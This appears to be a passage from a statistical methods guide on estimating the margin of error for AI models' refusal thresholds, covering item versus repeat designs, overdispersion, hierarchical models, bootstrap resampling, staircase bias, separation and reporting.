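Suppose a tester reports that a model's threshold on the birthday-joke ladder is rung 6.0, plus or minus 0.4. That margin could apply to the exact jokes in the test, to jokes of this kind in general, or to the model as people will find it over the coming months. Each interpretation needs a wider margin than the one before because it lets one more thing vary.

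### More items or more repeats?

The model in the earlier example switches sharply on any one series of wordings (s = 0.3 on a normal curve) but at different rungs for different series (t = 1.0), so its pooled curve has a scale of 1.04 rungs. A tester with 40 queries could use them in two ways.

One plan is to send 40 differently worded items, all close to the threshold, once each. The refusal rate then has a standard error of 0.5/√40. Dividing this by the slope of the cumulative normal curve at its midpoint, 1/(1.04 × √(2π)), gives a standard error of 0.21 rungs for the threshold.

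The other plan takes four series of wordings and runs a separate ten-query search on each. Each search locates its own threshold to within a standard error of about 0.12 rungs. But the four thresholds are a sample from a population with a spread of 1.0, so their mean has a standard error of

√((1.0² + 0.12²)/4) ≈ 0.50 rungs

| What the margin is about | 40 items, once each | 4 items, ten times each |
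|---|---|---|
| These exact items | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| This kind of request | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| This model over time | 0.45 | 0.64 |

The last row assumes that the threshold also varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.4 rungs, a figure chosen only for illustration. Repeating items works better for someone who cares only about four fixed prompts, such as a developer checking that an update hasn't changed the model's responses to them, but it is much worse for anyone else.

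Jordan found the same pattern in real data. On eight of nine models, 74 to 95% of the variance in the item-level effects of an earlier refusal came from real differences between items, not sampling noise. For Claude Opus 5, the true effects had a standard deviation of 31.2 percentage points across items. With 60 such items, the 95% margin would be 7.9 points even with unlimited replies, barely less than the 8.6 points from ten replies each. By the same arithmetic, sending 600 items once each would have cut the margin to about 4 points without adding conversations. But good items are harder to get than repeats, and Jordan had to start from 116 candidates to get 60.

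Repeating items is more useful on some tasks than on others. When Yang and Wang gave Opus 5 the same 18 physically impossible disk problems twice, it rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11. Replies to a single item varied enough that a second reply gave the tester new information.

The month-to-month row is the hardest to fill in, because a test run in one afternoon can't measure change over months. Yang and Wang gave Opus 5 those disks a third time with the same prompt, about a week after the second run, and it rejected 13. The rise could be due to chance, but they can't rule out a change in the service. To estimate a margin that covers change over time, a tester has to repeat the test on several dates.

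### Why binomial intervals are too narrow

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that replies are independent and that the probability of refusal depends only on the rung. This assumption holds for 40 items drawn at random and sent once each, however much the items differ, but fails when groups of replies share something, such as a wording, a topic or a day.

Let ρ be the correlation between two replies in the same group. With n replies per group, the variance of the refusal rate is larger than the binomial formula predicts by a factor of

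1 + (n − 1)ρ

At the threshold, ρ is twice the share of matching pairs, minus 1. In the sharp-switching example, two replies to the same item match 87% of the time, so ρ is 0.74. If the tester sends four items ten times each on a single rung, the factor is 7.7, and the 40 replies are worth about five independent ones. For Yang and Wang's disks, where 61% of verdicts matched, ρ would be about 0.2 and the factor about 3.

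Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, build it into the curve with a beta-binomial model. Where the ordinary model gives every group on a rung the same refusal rate p, theirs draws each group's rate from a beta distribution around p. In the notation used earlier for Beta distributions, this is

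Beta(pν, (1 − p)ν), with ρ = 1/(ν + 1)

A large ν reduces the model to the ordinary binomial, and a small ν allows rates close to 0 and 1. The fit estimates ν together with the threshold and slope, so the intervals widen to match the spread in the data. *Psignifit*, a free toolbox from the University of Tübingen, fits this model in MATLAB and Python.

An older check, the overdispersion factor, compares the scatter around a fitted curve with the scatter that independent replies would produce. For each rung, the tester squares the gap between the observed and fitted rates and divides by the binomial variance, p(1 − p)/n, where p is the fitted rate and n is the number of replies. If the replies are independent, the average of these ratios across rungs should be close to 1.

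| Rung | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted refusal rate | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Observed refusal rate | 20% | 15% | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| Squared gap ÷ binomial variance | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Dividing the total of 12.3 by five gives an average of about 2.5. Fitting a threshold and a slope removed some of the scatter, so it is fairer to divide by three, which gives 4.1. The standard errors should then be about √4.1 times, or roughly double, those the ordinary fit reports.

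This check can miss a serious error. Suppose the items on every rung come from the same four series of wordings, and the model happens to be lenient on those four. All the points then shift in the same direction and the fitted curve shifts with them, so the fit looks good even though the curve is in the wrong place. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the margin is wide enough. The analysis also has to take into account which series each reply came from.

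Changes in behaviour during a test have a similar effect. Schütt and colleagues describe work from 2011 by Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann, who simulated people whose performance improved with practice or fluctuated. Intervals from the binomial model were too narrow in both cases, and real experiments showed both kinds of change. They corrected for this by widening the intervals after the fit. *Audiovisual adaptation is expressed in spatial and decisional codes* instead used a beta-binomial fit to allow for variation between sessions. For refusals, widening the interval is reasonable if the threshold fluctuates, but if it shifted once, halfway through the test, two separate estimates would be more useful than a single estimate with a wide interval.

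### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model gives each item or topic its own threshold and assumes these thresholds come from a common distribution. Rouder and Mehrvarz (2026), in *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition*, recommend this for experiments with many people and few trials each. Their model has a separate threshold for each person but one curve shape for everyone, because a few trials per person aren't enough to estimate individual shapes. In a refusal test, topics would take the place of people.

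The model combines each topic's own data with the average over all topics. In a simplified version, the topic's own estimate gets the weight

t²/(t² + SE²)

Suppose thresholds vary between topics with a standard deviation of t = 1.0 around an average of rung 6, and one topic's search gives rung 8.0 with a standard error of 0.5. The search result gets a weight of 0.8, so the combined estimate is 7.6. Its standard error is 0.45, a modest improvement. In Rouder and Mehrvarz's illustration, with 200 simulated people and ten response times each, the average error fell from 71 to 60 milliseconds.

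This pull towards the average calls for some caution in a safety report. The topic where a model answers far more than usual may be the one readers most need to know about, and the combined estimate will make it look more like the other topics. It is best to publish the raw estimate beside the combined one.

*Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* (Mezzetti, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses hierarchical models to separate uncertainty within participants from uncertainty between them. The distinction is useful for refusals too. With 40 items, the average threshold has a 95% margin of 0.4 rungs, but the threshold for a user's next wording could easily be two rungs from that average.

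### Resampling items

The bootstrap estimates a margin by drawing new datasets from the old one and refitting the curve each time. If the data contain repeats, the tester should draw whole items, with all their replies, instead of single replies:

1. From k items, draw k at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Refit the curve to the replies for those items and record the threshold.
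3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the thresholds.

Jordan resampled items in this way, with 10,000 draws. The 60 items cover only 35 classes of institution, and two of the items are almost the same question about world religions. If a model treats requests about the same class alike, resampling whole classes would be safer.

With few items, the bootstrap understates the uncertainty. Four items can form only 35 different samples, and the spread between those samples is on average too small. In the example above, the bootstrap margin would typically be about 0.85 rungs. The correct margin is about 1.6 rungs, because four items are also too few to estimate t well, so the multiplier must increase from the usual 1.96 to 3.18.

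Schütt and colleagues also cite several studies in which bootstrap intervals for psychometric functions were too narrow. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005) found that Bayesian methods were likely to give more accurate estimates and intervals for datasets of the usual size, which they put at 50 to 1,000 trials. Most refusal searches are at the bottom of that range or below it.

### What adaptive choice does to the estimates

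In an adaptive test, earlier replies decide which rung comes next, so the trials are not a sample the tester planned in advance. For a Bayesian analysis this makes no difference. The probability of the whole record is a product over trials of

P(rung chosen | earlier replies) × P(reply | rung, curve)

The first factor is the same for every candidate curve because the search rule uses only the replies, not the true threshold. It therefore cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Kher and colleagues make this point about their own method, which they contrast with two earlier kinds of interval that assume a sample size fixed in advance.

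The argument holds only if the curve's form is right and the record is complete. If the tester throws away a run because it ended somewhere odd, the choice of data no longer cancels. Even when both conditions hold, a 95% posterior interval contains the true threshold 95% of the time only on average over thresholds drawn from the prior. Coverage can be lower for a model whose threshold is unlikely under the prior.

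Kaernbach showed in 2001 that slopes fitted to staircase data tend to be biased, even when the thresholds are about right. This happens because the response on a rung affects whether that rung is tested again. For example, a rung above the threshold tends to get another trial after an answer but not after a refusal. A refusal moves the staircase down, away from the rung, while an answer moves it up, and it must then pass through the same rung on its way back.

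Suppose the true refusal rate on a rung is 50%, and the rung gets a second trial only if the first reply is an answer. Half of all runs record a single refusal, for a rate of 100%. A quarter record an answer and then a refusal (50%), and a quarter record two answers (0%). The average across runs is 62.5%. Below the threshold, the same mechanism pushes the recorded rates down, so the curve looks too steep.

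Combining the raw trials before calculating the rate removes the bias in this example, since refusals make up half of all the replies. A tester with several staircases should therefore fit one curve to all the trials instead of averaging the slopes of separate fits. Too steep a slope also makes the threshold's margin of error too narrow.

### When the switch is too clean

Suppose a model answers all ten items on rung 5 and refuses all ten on rung 6. A logistic fit to these replies has no finite slope, even though they divide perfectly between the two rungs, a problem statisticians call separation. With the threshold at 5.5, the probability of these exact replies is 0.2% if s is 0.5, 21% if s is 0.2, 87% if s is 0.1 and 99.9% if s is 0.05. A smaller s always fits better, so the software keeps shrinking s until it reaches a built-in limit or fails to converge.

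The threshold is poorly determined too. Once s is very small, a threshold of 5.3 fits as well as 5.7, and more replies on the same two rungs won't distinguish them. The data do show that the switch lies between two particular requests and that s is probably not as large as 0.5. A prior on s will produce a finite estimate, but the prior will mostly determine the lower end of the estimate's interval.

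On Yang and Wang's steel beams, Claude Fable 5.1 switched cleanly between 0.03% and 0.1% beyond collapse, with six beams at each load. Their fitted width stopped at its lower bound, and they note that the fit can't determine where in that gap the step lies. A bootstrap of a related fit nevertheless gave a narrower interval, from 0.035% to 0.072%. Resampling can't help locate the step, because redrawing from six identical replies always gives six identical replies.

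Six replies per level are also too few to prove that the switch is sharp. A model that rejects 39% of beams at a given level would still accept six in a row about 5% of the time.

Separation can also make the fitted slope very steep because of a single reply. GPT-6-Astra rejected 33 of 34 impossible disks, and the fitted log-odds of rejection rose by 193 for each tenfold increase in the violation. GPT-6-Sol rejected 17 of 18, and its slope was −20. In both cases, the one accepted disk was at an end of the tested range. Yang and Wang mark both fits as separated, and neither trend was statistically significant.

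The threshold can be reported as a bracket, without fitting a curve. The upper end is the lowest tested level at which the model rejects at least half the items, provided it also does so at every higher tested level. The lower end is the next tested level down. For Fable's beams, the bracket runs from 0.03% to 0.1%. The bracket isn't a confidence interval, and with few replies per level, either end could be wrong.

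Still, it can keep a curve fit from producing a threshold the data don't support. One fit put Gemini 4 Argon's transition on beams at 4% beyond collapse, although the model rejected only 3 of 20 and its rejection rate stayed below half even at the largest violation. The model gave no answer in 15 of the 17 misses.

### Checking the margin by simulation

A tester can find out whether a procedure's 95% intervals deserve the name before sending a single query:

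1. Invent a model with a known threshold, slope, guess rate, lapse rate and spread between items.
2. Run the entire procedure on it, including the search rule, the stopping rule, the curve fit and the interval.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with freshly drawn items, and count how often the interval contains the true threshold.
4. Do the same for other plausible models, including some that break the assumptions of the fit.

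With 1,000 runs, the measured coverage is accurate to about 1.4 percentage points. For the 40-query example, theory predicts roughly these results when the target is this kind of request:

| Design and interval | Typical margin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 items once, binomial interval | 0.4 rungs | 95% |
| 4 items ten times, replies treated as independent | 0.4 rungs | 58% |
| 4 items ten times, bootstrap over items | 0.85 rungs | 81% |
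| 4 items ten times, multiplier of 3.18 | 1.6 rungs | 95% |

The third step matters most. If the simulation reuses the same four items in every run, the narrow interval will seem to work, because the target has become the threshold for those four items. For the same reason, the invented models should include one with a gentle curve, one with a high guess rate, and one whose threshold moves by half a rung partway through the test. If coverage falls to 80% under conditions the tester considers likely, the tester can widen the interval until coverage recovers, or change the design.

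### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to judge what the margin covers and to repeat the test:

- the threshold with its 95% interval, and the actual requests on either side of it where the tester can safely publish them
- whether the interval is about these items, this kind of request or the model over a stated period
- the number of rungs, items and replies per item, with the counts of refusals and answers on each rung
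- the slope, or a bound on it if the replies separate cleanly
- the definition of refusal, and the judge's error rates near the threshold
- the search rule, stopping rule and any prior, with the coverage found in simulation
- the model identifier, settings, surrounding context and dates

Sometimes the tester should report "no threshold found within the ladder" and explain why. If the model refused none of 40 different items on the top rung, its refusal rate there is probably below about 7%, and any threshold lies above the ladder. If it refused most items on the bottom rung, the threshold lies below the ladder. If the refusal rate stays near one half throughout, or crosses it more than once, a single threshold doesn't describe the model, and the tester should report the rate for each rung instead.
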